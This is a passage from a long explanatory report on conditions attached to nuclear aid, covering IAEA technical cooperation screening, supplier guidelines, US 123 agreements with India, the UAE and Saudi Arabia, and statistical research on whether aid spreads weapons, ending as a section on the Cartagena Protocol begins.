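The State Department could produce records of its response for only one of the 43 proposals. It may never have raised most of the concerns in Vienna, so these figures do not show that the IAEA overruled American objections 34 times. The low share of flagged proposals, under 3 per cent, does not show that the programme was safe either, because a project's title can make it look more or less risky than it is.

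The IAEA's own reviewers see much more than outsiders do. In November 2004, after a joint review with the Safeguards Department, the head of the technical cooperation programme assured the Board that the 2005–2006 projects contained "no elements of proliferation concerns" in the sensitive areas. But the agency would not tell the US Government Accountability Office how many proposals the department had flagged, and the auditors concluded that they could not assess how well this review worked.

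The State Department pointed out that nobody had shown that any project in the four listed countries had contributed to a programme for weapons of mass destruction. The GAO replied that the department had too little information to be fully confident that none had. The absence of a known case is weak evidence when so few people outside the IAEA have been able to look for one. The State Department doubted that the Board would agree to share proposals without the recipient's consent. It suggested that the IAEA instead publish its list of projects two months before the committee met, rather than the usual two weeks.

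American officials also thought the annex's list of four areas was too short. Knowledge of ordinary power reactors, which the list leaves out, might help a country design a reactor for producing plutonium. Experience in handling radioactive material could be useful too. In 1956, Bhabha had raised the same worry about training.

Training comes with the fewest checks. The programme awarded about 1,600 fellowships a year, and the IAEA did not systematically track whether former fellows still worked on peaceful projects. Of the 1,022 fellows who studied in the United States between 1997 and 2007, 23 came from countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty or on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism. Their subjects included insects, soil science and nuclear medicine, but also analytical nuclear physics. The State Department supported better tracking but warned that it would require more staff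 and money.

### Refusals and suspensions

The IAEA has occasionally withheld aid. The cases involved decisions by member states and did not follow automatically from the rules in the annex.

The IAEA suspended its technical assistance to Israel after Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981, according to Naharnet's *Iran withdraws resolution banning attacks on nuclear sites following US pressure*. The suspension was a response to the attack, not to any misuse of the aid.

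In 2006, Iran asked the IAEA for help with a research reactor it was building near Arak, in a proposal titled "Strengthening Safety Capabilities for the Construction of a Research Reactor". Iran said the reactor would make medical isotopes, and the Secretariat backed the project. The United States and other members objected that a heavy-water reactor could produce plutonium for weapons. The Board did not approve the request.

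The annex would probably not have stopped the project. It covers the production of heavy water but does not list reactors that use it, and Iran already had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. However, INFCIRC/267 excludes aid for uses that "could contribute to the proliferation of nuclear weapons", which gave the Board a wider ground for refusal. Safety and non-proliferation also conflicted in this case. Advice on building the reactor safely might have protected people living nearby, but it would also have helped Iran finish the reactor.

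In September 2005, the IAEA Board of Governors found that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations. The finding did not affect Iran's existing aid projects. Restrictions came only after December 2006, when the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1737, which barred IAEA technical cooperation related to Iran's most sensitive nuclear work. In February 2007, about 17 months after the Board's finding, the Director General listed 22 projects that either could not go ahead or could do so only case by case.

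In November 2008, by contrast, the IAEA's Board approved Syria's request for a feasibility study for a nuclear power plant while the agency was investigating claims that Syria had secretly built a reactor. The United States and several other governments had called approval "wholly inappropriate", but the Director General thought it would be wrong to block the project before the agency had verified the claims. The United States let it pass after receiving assurances that the IAEA would monitor the project closely and ensure that Syria used any equipment only as intended.

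Some of the suspicion about Syria later proved justified. After the Assad government fell, the new authorities disclosed sites and materials that Syria had never declared, according to *Syria welcomes decision adopted by IAEA Board of Governors* (Eyon, 2026), a report from the country's state news agency. The Board closed the outstanding questions by consensus in September 2026. A week later, Syria and the IAEA signed a framework for future technical cooperation (Alalouni, 2026, *Syria, IAEA sign Country Programme Framework*). None of this shows that the 2008 study helped any secret work.

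### The programme in 2025 and 2026

The programme still costs far less than a single power reactor. The fund's target for 2026 is €98 million, according to the *Statement of the G-77 and China* (2025), which the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, delivered to the Board's committee that November. The Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna counted over 450 new projects for 2026 and 2027.

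By the end of October 2025, members had contributed €70.6 million, or 72.1 per cent of that year's target, according to a summary by AllMind AI. The Group of 77 complained that this rate was lower than in earlier years. It also pointed out that the fund cannot cover €69.3 million of 2026 activities in proposed projects. Donors can choose to pay for these activities individually. The larger this unfunded share becomes, the more donors' preferences determine which countries get help, even though the agency's rules leave the choice of aid to the recipients.

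The group also asked the Secretariat to state in future programmes that recipient governments define the aid they receive. The 1979 rules already include this principle, but the group wanted it repeated in each programme's explanation of how the agency selects projects.

Who should receive aid is also in dispute. In September 2025 the IAEA's General Conference, in which all members vote, adopted a resolution on technical assistance to the Palestinians, particularly in Gaza (Ahram Online, *IAEA adopts Egypt-led resolution to boost technical assistance for Palestine*, 2025). Two months later the Group of 77 was still asking the Secretariat to carry out the resolution as soon as possible, and wanted experts to assess the danger from any radioactive sources in Gaza's destroyed hospitals.

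Governments disagree about whether the restrictions that Resolution 1737 placed on Iran in 2006 apply. The 2015 nuclear deal had replaced the earlier UN sanctions, and Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in the deal to bring the sanctions back. According to UN transcripts, Britain told the Security Council that this process was complete on 28 September 2025 and that Resolution 1737 was in force again, but Russia's delegate said in 2026 that the resolution had "long ago lost its force and relevance".

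The IAEA's Board sided with Britain in November 2025, when it asked the Director General to implement and report on Resolution 1737 and five related resolutions "consistent with past practice" (IAEA, 2026). Resolution 1737, if in force, bans aid for Iran's sensitive nuclear work.

The Board could also restrict aid under the agency's own Statute. On 10 June 2026, it voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to adopt the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a resolution deploring Iran's failure to correct its breaches over the previous year. The resolution cites the Statute's article allowing the Board to cut off aid but does not order a suspension.

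## Why do nuclear suppliers add conditions of their own, and do they hold?

IAEA inspectors can report that a country has diverted plutonium or enriched uranium from civilian use, but they cannot stop the country from producing either. A member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may build an enrichment or reprocessing plant, store the product under inspection, and then leave the treaty at three months' notice with most of what it needs for a weapon.

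In the mid-1970s France was negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to Pakistan and South Korea, and in 1975 West Germany agreed to supply Brazil with both enrichment and reprocessing plants. The buyers would have accepted IAEA inspection of the plants, which was all the agency's rules required. After India's 1974 nuclear test, the United States and Canada wanted further conditions. But an exporter that demanded them on its own would probably lose the order to one that didn't, so they needed the other suppliers to agree.

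### What the suppliers agreed

Seven governments, including the Soviet Union and France, began meeting in London in 1975. French participation mattered because France did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, so the treaty's rule on exports did not bind it. The meetings grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. Under its first guidelines, published in 1978, members were to require safeguards on whatever they exported and to show "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants.

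Until 1992, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines let members sell a reactor to a country that had uninspected nuclear plants of its own. That year, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the group made comprehensive safeguards a condition of supplying anything on its trigger list to any country that the Non-Proliferation Treaty classes as a non-nuclear-weapon state. The treaty classes India, Pakistan and Israel this way, so the rule cut them off from most nuclear trade.

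In 2011 the group added criteria for enrichment and reprocessing exports. The recipient should belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and comply with it, have effective export controls, and accept international safety standards. It should also have an Additional Protocol in force, which lets inspectors look for undeclared activity. For countries without a protocol, the group allowed an alternative that includes a "regional accounting and control arrangement" approved by the IAEA's board. Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other's plants, have such an arrangement.

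Because the guidelines are not binding, one large supplier can read the criteria loosely, and the others can then cite its example.

### What a 123 agreement contains

The United States has written its own conditions into law. Under Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress tightened in 1978, a country must sign a "123 agreement" before American companies can sell it reactors or their fuel. The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that opposes the recent agreement with Saudi Arabia, counts nine conditions that the partner must accept. The main ones are:

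- Safeguards stay on the transferred material and equipment permanently, and a partner without nuclear weapons accepts comprehensive safeguards.
- The partner does not use the transfers for nuclear explosives or for any other military purpose, which rules out submarine fuel.
- It guards the material and does not pass it to another country without American consent.
- It obtains American consent before enriching or reprocessing material covered by the agreement.
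- If it explodes a nuclear device or violates its IAEA safeguards agreement, the United States may demand the transfers back.

The right to consent covers material produced in American equipment as well as material the United States supplied. If a country buys an American reactor and runs it on uranium from Kazakhstan, it needs US permission to extract plutonium from the used fuel, because the plutonium formed inside an American reactor. The United States sometimes gives permission in advance, as it did for reprocessing in Japan. But the right does not apply if the country builds its own centrifuges and feeds them with its own uranium, because it is using nothing American.

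To close that gap, American officials have sometimes asked for the "gold standard", a promise to give up enrichment and reprocessing entirely, whatever the origin of the material. Members of Congress often include the Additional Protocol in the term. Section 123 requires neither. In *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, Menton (2026) finds that only two of the 26 agreements in force meet the gold standard, those with the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan. The Additional Protocol is a much more common condition, and Menton finds that every American partner except Argentina and Brazil has committed to it.

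The right of return is hard to use because a supplier cannot take back a power reactor that is radioactive after ten years of operation. The right is more useful for recovering fresh fuel or for justifying an end to supply.

Congress reviews each agreement for 90 days of continuous session, a count that leaves out long recesses. If Congress does nothing, the agreement takes effect. Blocking it requires a resolution of disapproval from both houses, which the president can veto, so in practice opponents need two-thirds of each house. If the president has waived any of the nine conditions, the agreement takes effect only if both houses vote for it.

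The Additional Protocol has weaker legal protection than the nine conditions, which take a vote of Congress to drop. A law passed for the 2020 budget year bars the president from submitting the required proliferation assessment to Congress if the partner has no protocol in place. But the Arms Control Association explains that the president can get around this by sending Congress a report on how the agreement would serve national security without contributing to proliferation.

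### India and the United Arab Emirates

India, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia received very different terms from the same supplier:

| | India (2008) | UAE (2009) | Saudi Arabia (signed 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty | No | Yes | Yes |
| IAEA inspection | Plants India lists as civilian | All nuclear material | All nuclear material, with extra access at some sites |
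| Additional Protocol | A reduced version | Yes | No |
| Enrichment and reprocessing | Keeps its own plants | Renounced | Enrichment possible after a joint study |
| Congress | Had to approve | Could block | Can block |
| Power reactors bought from US firms | None | None | None yet |

India could not meet the American condition of comprehensive safeguards because it keeps some of its nuclear plants for making weapons. In 2006 Congress passed the Hyde Act, which allowed an exemption. The Nuclear Suppliers Group then had to exempt India from its own 1992 rule, and did so in September 2008.

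In return, India agreed to separate its civilian and military plants and to open the civilian ones to inspectors. It said it would continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and would not export enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it. It also signed an Additional Protocol. As a country outside the treaty, India did not have to accept the whole model text, and critics regard its version as weak.

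India chose which plants to open to inspection, so inspectors can verify only that those plants are not contributing to its weapons. The suppliers' 2011 criteria also limit India's exemption. They require buyers of enrichment or reprocessing technology to belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India has not joined, so members of the group should still not sell India this technology.

The UAE had no reactors when it signed its 2009 agreement with the United States. World Nuclear News' *Saudi Arabia, USA sign nuclear agreements* recounts that the agreement barred the UAE from developing enrichment at home. It also barred reprocessing. The UAE obtained a clause that lets it ask for new terms if the United States gives a neighbour more generous ones, so its promise depends partly on what other governments in the region are offered.

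### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia negotiated with the United States for more than a decade and refused both the Additional Protocol and a ban on enrichment. In 2020, during his first term, President Trump told the IAEA's members that "All countries should adopt the Additional Protocol", according to a November 2026 brief from the Arms Control Association. By November 2025, his second administration had dropped the demand for the protocol and sent Congress the report that the law requires. The two countries' energy ministers signed a 30-year agreement in July 2026.

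Saudi Arabia accepted comprehensive safeguards in 2009 but also had a small quantities protocol, which suspends most inspections in countries with little nuclear material. It gave up the protocol in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*.

The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a bilateral safeguards agreement in place of the Additional Protocol. The IAEA would carry it out, and the agency's board must approve it before any cooperation begins. Saudi Arabia must list the "covered sites" where it works with the United States, describe every building where that work takes place, and give the IAEA a ten-year plan for its nuclear fuel activities. Inspectors could visit a covered site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they were already there, and could take environmental samples.

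The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, called these measures "added layers of very stringent verification". They go beyond ordinary comprehensive safeguards, but they apply only where Saudi Arabia is cooperating with the United States, much as the agency's early item-specific safeguards applied only to what a supplier had delivered.

If a Saudi workshop made centrifuge parts outside any covered site and held no uranium, the Additional Protocol would require Saudi Arabia to declare it and would let inspectors visit even if it were undeclared. The bilateral agreement does not require this declaration. If a visit to a covered site leaves a question open, the two governments and the IAEA must consult on how to settle it. The IAEA could still ask for a special inspection under the comprehensive agreement, but it has rarely used that power.

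The Trump administration has described the agreement's terms as strong, but it acknowledges in its unclassified assessment, which the Arms Control Association reviewed, that Saudi Arabia "currently lacks comprehensive export control and dual-use regulations". Effective export controls are one of the suppliers' criteria for receiving enrichment technology.

### The path to enrichment

The agreement does not oblige the United States to supply enrichment technology, and it excludes the transfer of centrifuge designs. It sets up a two-year joint study of whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia makes commercial sense. After that, the two governments could agree in writing to enrich uranium covered by the agreement up to 5 per cent. A further study could lead to a limit of 20 per cent, the ceiling in the suppliers' guidelines.

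Most of the work of making weapons-grade uranium comes at the start. Enriching natural uranium to 5 per cent uranium-235 takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90 per cent, which is weapons grade. Enriching it to 20 per cent takes about nine-tenths, so a country with a stockpile at that level would have little left to do. These fractions compare the work per kilogram of uranium-235 in the product and assume that the plant's waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235.

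If the study favours enrichment, the United States might build and run the plant itself as a "black box", keeping Saudi staff away from the centrifuges. This would fit the suppliers' rule against exporting equipment on terms that let the recipient copy it. But the Saudi nuclear regulator might need to know how it worked, and the Saudi government could seize the plant if relations broke down.

*Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that, if the study goes against enrichment, Saudi Arabia would be free after ten years to develop it alone or with another partner. The administration also sent Congress two confidential letters, which may contain the details. If the report is right, a negative study would only delay Saudi enrichment, though the delay may still be useful. Menton thinks the study is unlikely to find a good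 case for enrichment in a country with no power reactor, since most countries can buy enriched uranium more cheaply than they can make it.

### Has the agreement entered into force?

The Saudi agreement was not yet in force at the beginning of December 2026. The administration submitted it to Congress on 24 August, and in October Senator Jeff Merkley's office announced a resolution to block it. Merkley and his co-sponsor, Edward Markey, expected a Senate vote within days, but the resolution was unlikely to pass both houses, according to The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026). The agreement would probably take effect later in December, according to *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), an analysis by AGSI, a Washington institute on the Gulf.

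The agreement would still face two obstacles. The Democrats take control of Congress in January, and Merkley and Markey have promised to keep trying to stop it or add restrictions. President Trump announced on 23 July, after both ministers had signed, that approval was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The agreement does not contain this condition, and Saudi Arabia has not publicly accepted it.

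### Does competition weaken the conditions?

Competition lets a buyer avoid a strict supplier. Saudi Arabia has invited bids for its first two power reactors from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies. Menton writes that Russia and China dominate the reactor market and that other suppliers have not usually asked for the same assurances as the United States. A supplier that insists on stricter conditions may lose the sale, so each has a reason to ask for less.

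The administration argues in its defence that losing the sale also means losing influence. In its November 2025 report to Congress, quoted in PBS's *Proposed Saudi-U.S. deal could allow uranium enrichment, arms control experts warn*, it blamed "failed policies of inaction and indecision" for letting competitors get ahead. Even a lenient 123 agreement includes consent rights, a ban on military use and permanent safeguards on what the United States supplies. If Saudi Arabia bought from Russia or China instead, the United States would have none of these protections.

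The disagreement is partly about quantities that nobody can measure well. Let *S* be the assurance against weapons that strict terms would give, *W* the assurance from weaker terms that the buyer is sure to accept, and *R* the assurance that remains if the buyer refuses and goes elsewhere or builds nothing. If *q* is the chance that it accepts the strict terms, and *C* is the harm that weaker terms do to agreements with other countries, the weaker offer is better when

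*W* − *C* > *q* × *S* + (1 − *q*) × *R*.

Defenders of the Saudi agreement think *q* and *R* are low. Critics think that *C* is high and that *R* is not as low as the administration fears.

The UAE accepted the strictest terms even though other suppliers were competing to sell it reactors, so competition does not always prevent strict conditions. But the UAE had announced in 2008 that it would forgo enrichment, so the agreement made an existing policy binding. The UAE then bought its reactors from South Korea, but the United States kept some leverage because the South Korean design used American technology.

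India was almost certain to reject comprehensive safeguards. When the 1978 law made them a condition of American supply, India refused, and France, whose terms were less strict, replaced the United States as the fuel supplier for the reactors at Tarapur. India's other plants stayed uninspected. The softer terms of 2008 brought more of those plants under inspection, but they did not bring the commercial influence the Bush administration had predicted, as no American company has sold India a reactor since then. The 2008 exemption let every member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group trade with India, so other suppliers gained from an opening the United States had negotiated.

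Firm American demands held up talks with Saudi Arabia and Jordan, according to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, while an agreement with Vietnam that fell short of the gold standard took effect in 2014. But in more than a decade of deadlock, no rival built Saudi Arabia a power reactor or supplied it with enrichment technology. This suggests the United States could have held out longer without losing the market, though the invitation for bids may have made waiting riskier.

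Competition may explain why the United States dropped the Additional Protocol, since rival suppliers might have sold reactors without it, but it does not explain why the United States accepted a path to enrichment. Neither Russia nor China has shown much interest in exporting enrichment technology. Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, prefers to sell reactors with fuel for their whole lifetime, and a customer that enriches its own uranium needs less Russian fuel. Enrichment was a long-standing Saudi demand, and the administration may have accepted it to win reactor orders or for wider political reasons.

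The softer agreement's influence will depend on how much of the Saudi programme is American. The kingdom has agreed to work with "qualified suppliers" for its reactors and fuel, and the confidential letters reportedly promise American firms some exclusivity. If those firms build everything, the bilateral safeguards will cover most of the programme. If Saudi Arabia later builds an enrichment plant with another partner, the country's comprehensive safeguards would cover it, but the extra inspections probably would not.

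The damage to other agreements may appear sooner. The UAE can cite its revision clause if it considers the Saudi terms more generous. South Korea's agreement already allowed enrichment below 20 per cent if a joint commission approved, and in November 2025 the United States dropped its opposition to South Korea using that option. Iran, which has long objected to facing stricter limits than other countries, would have a new reason to refuse the Additional Protocol.

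## Did conditional nuclear aid restrain the spread of weapons?

People often merge two claims about nuclear aid: that it makes a country more capable of building a bomb, and that the attached conditions make the country less likely to try. Both could be true. Engineers might learn a good deal about plutonium from a reactor, while inspections and the fear of losing fuel supplies deter their government from using that knowledge to build a weapon. Political scientists have tested statistically whether countries that receive aid go on to seek weapons, but most of these studies measure the aid and not the conditions.

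### Studies that link aid to weapons

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) makes the broadest case against civilian nuclear aid. It covers more than 2,000 bilateral nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Statistical tests showed that countries receiving aid were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to complete one, especially if they faced security threats. This held even for aid that seems harmless, such as training scientists. In a Council on Foreign Relations article about a later book, Fuhrmann wrote that the risk is greatest when an international crisis follows the aid.

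A country can sign a nuclear agreement without receiving technology. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Miller counts more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data, including Ireland, Luxembourg and New Zealand, that signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. The number of agreements may partly reflect a government's interest in nuclear technology rather than how much it received.

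*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) examined only "sensitive" assistance, meaning help with designing or building a weapon, the supply of a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help with an enrichment or reprocessing plant. It covered 156 countries from 1945 to 2000, 12 of which received such assistance. After adjustment for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and political system, the risk of acquiring the bomb in a given year was about eight times as high for recipients as for other countries. Among the 18 countries that had a weapons programme, it was a little over four times as high for recipients.

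These estimates depend on three countries. Of the nine states that acquired nuclear weapons in the period, only China, Israel and Pakistan had received sensitive assistance. The result remains statistically significant if Kroenig drops any one of the three, but not if he drops any two. The standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 28 times the risk. Classifying the cases is also difficult. Kroenig describes Egypt as unable to obtain substantial help, but also lists it as receiving French reprocessing technology in 1980.

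Kroenig's results do not support Fuhrmann's broader claim. In Kroenig's models, countries that received foreign help with ordinary research and power reactors were less likely to acquire weapons, although the difference was statistically significant in only some models.

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) analysed data on the IAEA's technical cooperation projects since 1972. They found that aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to handling used fuel, was a significant and sizeable factor in states' decisions to seek weapons. They argue that some of this aid makes a weapons programme cheaper. But recipient governments choose which projects to request, so a government already considering weapons may have requested fuel-cycle projects for that reason. The data also begin more than thirty years before the IAEA's Safeguards Department started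 reviewing projects in 2004, so the finding may be of little use for judging the programme under its present screening.

### How a correlation can appear without any effect

Suppose that 20 out of 100 countries want nuclear weapons. They want nuclear technology more than the rest do, so 16 of the 20 obtain aid, compared with 24 of the other 80. Suppose also that aid makes no difference, and that a quarter of the countries that want weapons start a weapons programme with or without it, while none of the others do.

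| | Programmes among aided countries | Programmes among unaided countries |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that want weapons | 4 of 16 (25%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Countries that do not | 0 of 24 | 0 of 56 |
| All countries | 4 of 40 (10%) | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |

Countries that receive nuclear aid already differ from those that don't, which statisticians call a selection problem. In a comparison of all countries, those with aid would be six times as likely to start a weapons programme as those without it. Comparing only the countries that want weapons would show that aid has no effect, but governments rarely admit to wanting them.

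Suppliers can create the opposite bias by refusing most of the countries they suspect. If they help only 4 of those 20 countries and 36 of the others, then 1 of the 40 aided countries starts a programme (2.5 per cent), compared with 4 of the 60 unaided ones (6.7 per cent). Aid now seems to prevent weapons programmes, although it still has no effect.

The direction of the bias therefore depends on how suppliers choose recipients. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann found very little evidence that concern about proliferation determined who received civilian agreements. In *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) found that the supplier's strategic position mattered most for sensitive assistance. Suppliers were more likely to help a country that shared an enemy with them. Such a country also has more reason than most to want a bomb, so the studies of sensitive aid probably overstate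 its effect unless they adjust for the danger each recipient faced.

Kroenig tried to adjust for this in several ways. The main model controls for whether a country had a long-running rivalry. Another test matched each year in which a country had received sensitive aid with a similar case without it, based on income, industry, rivalries, alliances, political system and trade. In that test, the estimated risk for recipients rose to about thirteen times that of similar countries without aid. But researchers can match countries only on what they can measure, and two countries with similar incomes and rivals may still differ in whether their leaders have decided to build a bomb.

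Comparing only countries with weapons programmes deals with selection more directly, since all of them had shown that they wanted weapons. In that group, the estimate falls from about eight times the risk to about four, as one would expect if selection explained part of the original result. However, some of those governments wanted a bomb more than others and may have looked harder for help.

Miller checked whether countries' reactors or weapons programmes came first. Ten countries have pursued nuclear weapons while running a nuclear energy programme, which Miller defines as having at least one power reactor operating or under construction. In five of them (France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan), the weapons effort came first, so the reactors cannot have caused it. Of the other five, only Argentina had an operating power reactor before it began to pursue weapons, and scholars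 dispute whether it ever meant to acquire them.

### Why reactors rarely led to bombs

In Miller's main test, which covers 1954 to 2000, countries with an operating power reactor started weapons programmes at a rate of 0.17 per cent a year, compared with 0.25 per cent for other countries. Counting reactors under construction reverses the comparison, with rates of 0.51 per cent for countries with reactors and 0.20 per cent for the rest. These rates are based on only 15 new weapons programmes, including one in a country with an operating reactor and three in countries still building one.

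Miller then ran nine regression models, using three measures of nuclear energy and different sets of controls. Seven showed a negative association between energy programmes and the pursuit of weapons, but none of the nine results was statistically significant at the usual 95 per cent level. In the model that adjusted for wealth and industry and counted reactors under construction, the odds of starting a weapons programme were 40 per cent higher in countries with reactors. In the same model, the odds were about seven times as high in countries with an industrial base.

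With so few cases, Miller's tests could easily miss a moderate effect. A 40 per cent increase in the odds would matter if it were real, but it cannot be distinguished from zero with these data. Miller acknowledges this but points out that most of the estimates were small and negative, which one would not expect if reactors strongly encouraged weapons programmes.

The evidence on finishing a bomb is weaker still. Of the nine countries that had an energy programme while seeking weapons, four succeeded, compared with three of the eight that had none. North Korea is in the second group because its only power reactor project, a foreign one, stopped soon after construction began. Moving it to the first group would change the success rates to 50 per cent with an energy programme and 29 per cent without.

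Miller and Fuhrmann could both be right, since Miller studies power reactors and Fuhrmann studies nuclear aid more broadly. A research reactor and some foreign training give a country knowledge without making it depend on imports for its electricity, whereas a country that runs power reactors usually also depends on imported fuel that it could lose. Miller thinks this is why the broader category of aid may encourage weapons programmes when power reactors do not.

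Other researchers have disputed whether aid raises the risk. Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, reports that Philipp Bleek's statistical models supported neither Fuhrmann's findings nor Kroenig's. In some models, states that received civilian aid were significantly less likely to acquire weapons. Bleek did not believe that aid could have this effect and suspected that the models had left out a factor. Alexander Montgomery obtained a similar result and was more willing to accept it.

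Hymans suggests that aid might hold a weapons programme back by giving scientists other options. Besides technology, a bomb requires scientists who will spend years on a secret project that most of the world opposes. Foreign training and contacts open other careers to them, let them emigrate, and leave them with less to fear if they object to the government's plans. Many studies instead assume that the recipient gets whatever the supplier gives.

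Hymans's test case is Yugoslavia under Tito, which received generous nuclear aid from the United States, the Soviet Union and European states when controls on such aid were minimal. That should have made a bomb more likely, but many Yugoslav scientists left or resisted, and Hymans argues that their foreign ties hastened the programme's collapse. One country is not enough to establish how often this happens, and Hymans accepts that aid has helped some other weapons programmes. But if Hymans is right about Yugoslavia, the conditions on its aid probably had little to do with the outcome, because there were so few.

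### Evidence on the conditions themselves

The best test of the conditions would compare countries that were equally interested in weapons and received similar aid, some on strict terms and others on lenient ones. Kroenig's and Miller's main models do not make this comparison, because they record whether a country had the technology but not the terms on which it came. Miller concludes that the technical help from an energy programme and the political obstacles it creates roughly cancel out, but the result would be the same if both effects were close to zero.

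The three countries behind Kroenig's main result are weak evidence about conditions, because their suppliers were hardly trying to prevent a bomb. France gave Israel a weapon design and let Israeli observers attend its nuclear tests, and China gave Pakistan a design and highly enriched uranium. The Soviet Union helped China partly to strengthen its ability to deter an American attack. By contrast, Brazil bought West German enrichment and reprocessing technology that was to come under IAEA inspection, and it never built a bomb. This fits the view that conditions help, but Brazil also had less reason than Israel or Pakistan to fear its neighbours.

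Kroenig also found that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, who must accept comprehensive safeguards, were less likely to acquire weapons. This is weak evidence that safeguards work, because a government that doesn't want weapons gives up little by joining. Kroenig suggests that the treaty may also explain why countries with foreign-built reactors were less likely to acquire the bomb, since some governments may have been willing to give up weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear technology.

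Miller offers more direct evidence on whether outsiders notice a weapons programme, drawn from 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries pursuing weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 15 per cent of assessments where the country had a nuclear energy programme and 52 per cent where it didn't. They overestimated it in 48 per cent and 15 per cent respectively. Having an energy programme seems to have made analysts more suspicious of a country, but their assessments were only slightly more likely to be accurate (37 per cent against 33 per cent).

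Inspection is only one possible reason for the extra suspicion. Intelligence agencies can also track an energy programme's foreign purchases and watch its large sites. The assessments are an incomplete sample, since the US government chose which to declassify.

The evidence is better that threats to cut off supplies restrained weapons programmes. At a meeting in 1977, most of the Taiwanese officials said that Taiwan had to accept American demands about its nuclear programme. Nuclear plants would soon generate half of Taiwan's electricity, and the United States controlled the fuel. Canada threatened to block South Korea's purchase of power reactors unless South Korea agreed not to build a reprocessing plant. Both Taiwan and South Korea gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s.

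Sweden originally planned to make plutonium for weapons as a by-product of nuclear power. But the reactors used American heavy water, and making weapons with it would have violated the spirit of Sweden's agreement with the United States. In the early 1960s, Swedish officials considered a cheaper reactor design, but it needed enriched American fuel, which came with inspections. The United States kept the price of that fuel low to encourage countries to choose such reactors.

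These cases show how a supplier can attach serious consequences to a breach, but the circumstances were favourable. Taiwan, South Korea and Sweden were all friendly with the United States. Taiwan and South Korea also relied on it for protection, and Miller thinks American threats to withdraw security support and foreign aid also played a key role in those two cases. It is hard to tell how much the threat to cut off nuclear supplies would have achieved alone.

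Between 1945 and 2000, the United States had sanctions in place in 29 per cent of the years in which a country with a nuclear energy programme was pursuing weapons, compared with 9 per cent for countries without such a programme. But it waived sanctions on India and Pakistan when other foreign policy goals took priority, and both countries built weapons. South African leaders had little to gain by stopping their weapons programme, because they expected the sanctions, which were also a response to apartheid, to continue anyway.

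Miller recommends that the United States stop demanding that buyers forgo enrichment and reprocessing (the "gold standard"), because this demand can drive them to other suppliers. The reactor data do not test this advice, because they do not compare countries that accepted the gold standard with those that refused it.

A government can also avoid the conditions by building in secret, as Iraq did with enrichment in the 1980s. In 1983 the CIA reported that it had identified no Iraqi weapons programme, and judged that Iraq would need a large foreign reactor to have a weapons capability by the 1990s. By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was probably only a few years from a basic weapon, even though it had not bought a power reactor.

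## What changes when the importing country sets the conditions, as under the Cartagena Protocol?

In nuclear trade, suppliers wrote most of the conditions and many buyers objected to them. With genetically modified crops, many developing countries that expected to import them asked for safety rules, and the main grain exporters resisted. The resulting Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety took effect in September 2003. Under its rule of advance informed agreement, an importing country must consent before the first shipment of a modified organism meant for release into its environment.

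The Cartagena Protocol covers "living modified organisms", which are living things with a new combination of genetic material produced through modern biotechnology (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2000). This includes maize seed with a bacterial gene that makes the plant poisonous to caterpillars, but not flour made from that maize, because flour can't grow.

### Who asked for the rules

Governments negotiated in five groups. Most developing countries belonged to the Like-Minded Group, which wanted the consent rule to cover as many organisms as possible, including grain. Many of its members had no law on modified crops and few scientists who could assess such crops. The Miami Group consisted of Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States and Uruguay. These exporters feared that separate approvals in every country would delay bulk shipments, and that governments would use safety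 as a pretext to protect their own farmers.

The European Union wanted governments to be free to act before the science was settled. A group that included Japan, Mexico, Norway and Switzerland looked for compromises, and the countries of Central and Eastern Europe formed the fifth group. Argentina, Chile and Uruguay sided with the United States, so the main division was more between exporters and importers than between rich and poor countries.

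A working group met six times between 1996 and 1999, but the talks broke down in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999. Governments adopted the treaty in Montreal in January 2000, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental negotiations. The compromise set a strict rule for seed and a much lighter one for grain. The legal scholar Philippe Cullet points out that the Protocol is a trade agreement as well as an environmental one, because it mainly regulates trade in modified organisms.

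### One shipment of seed

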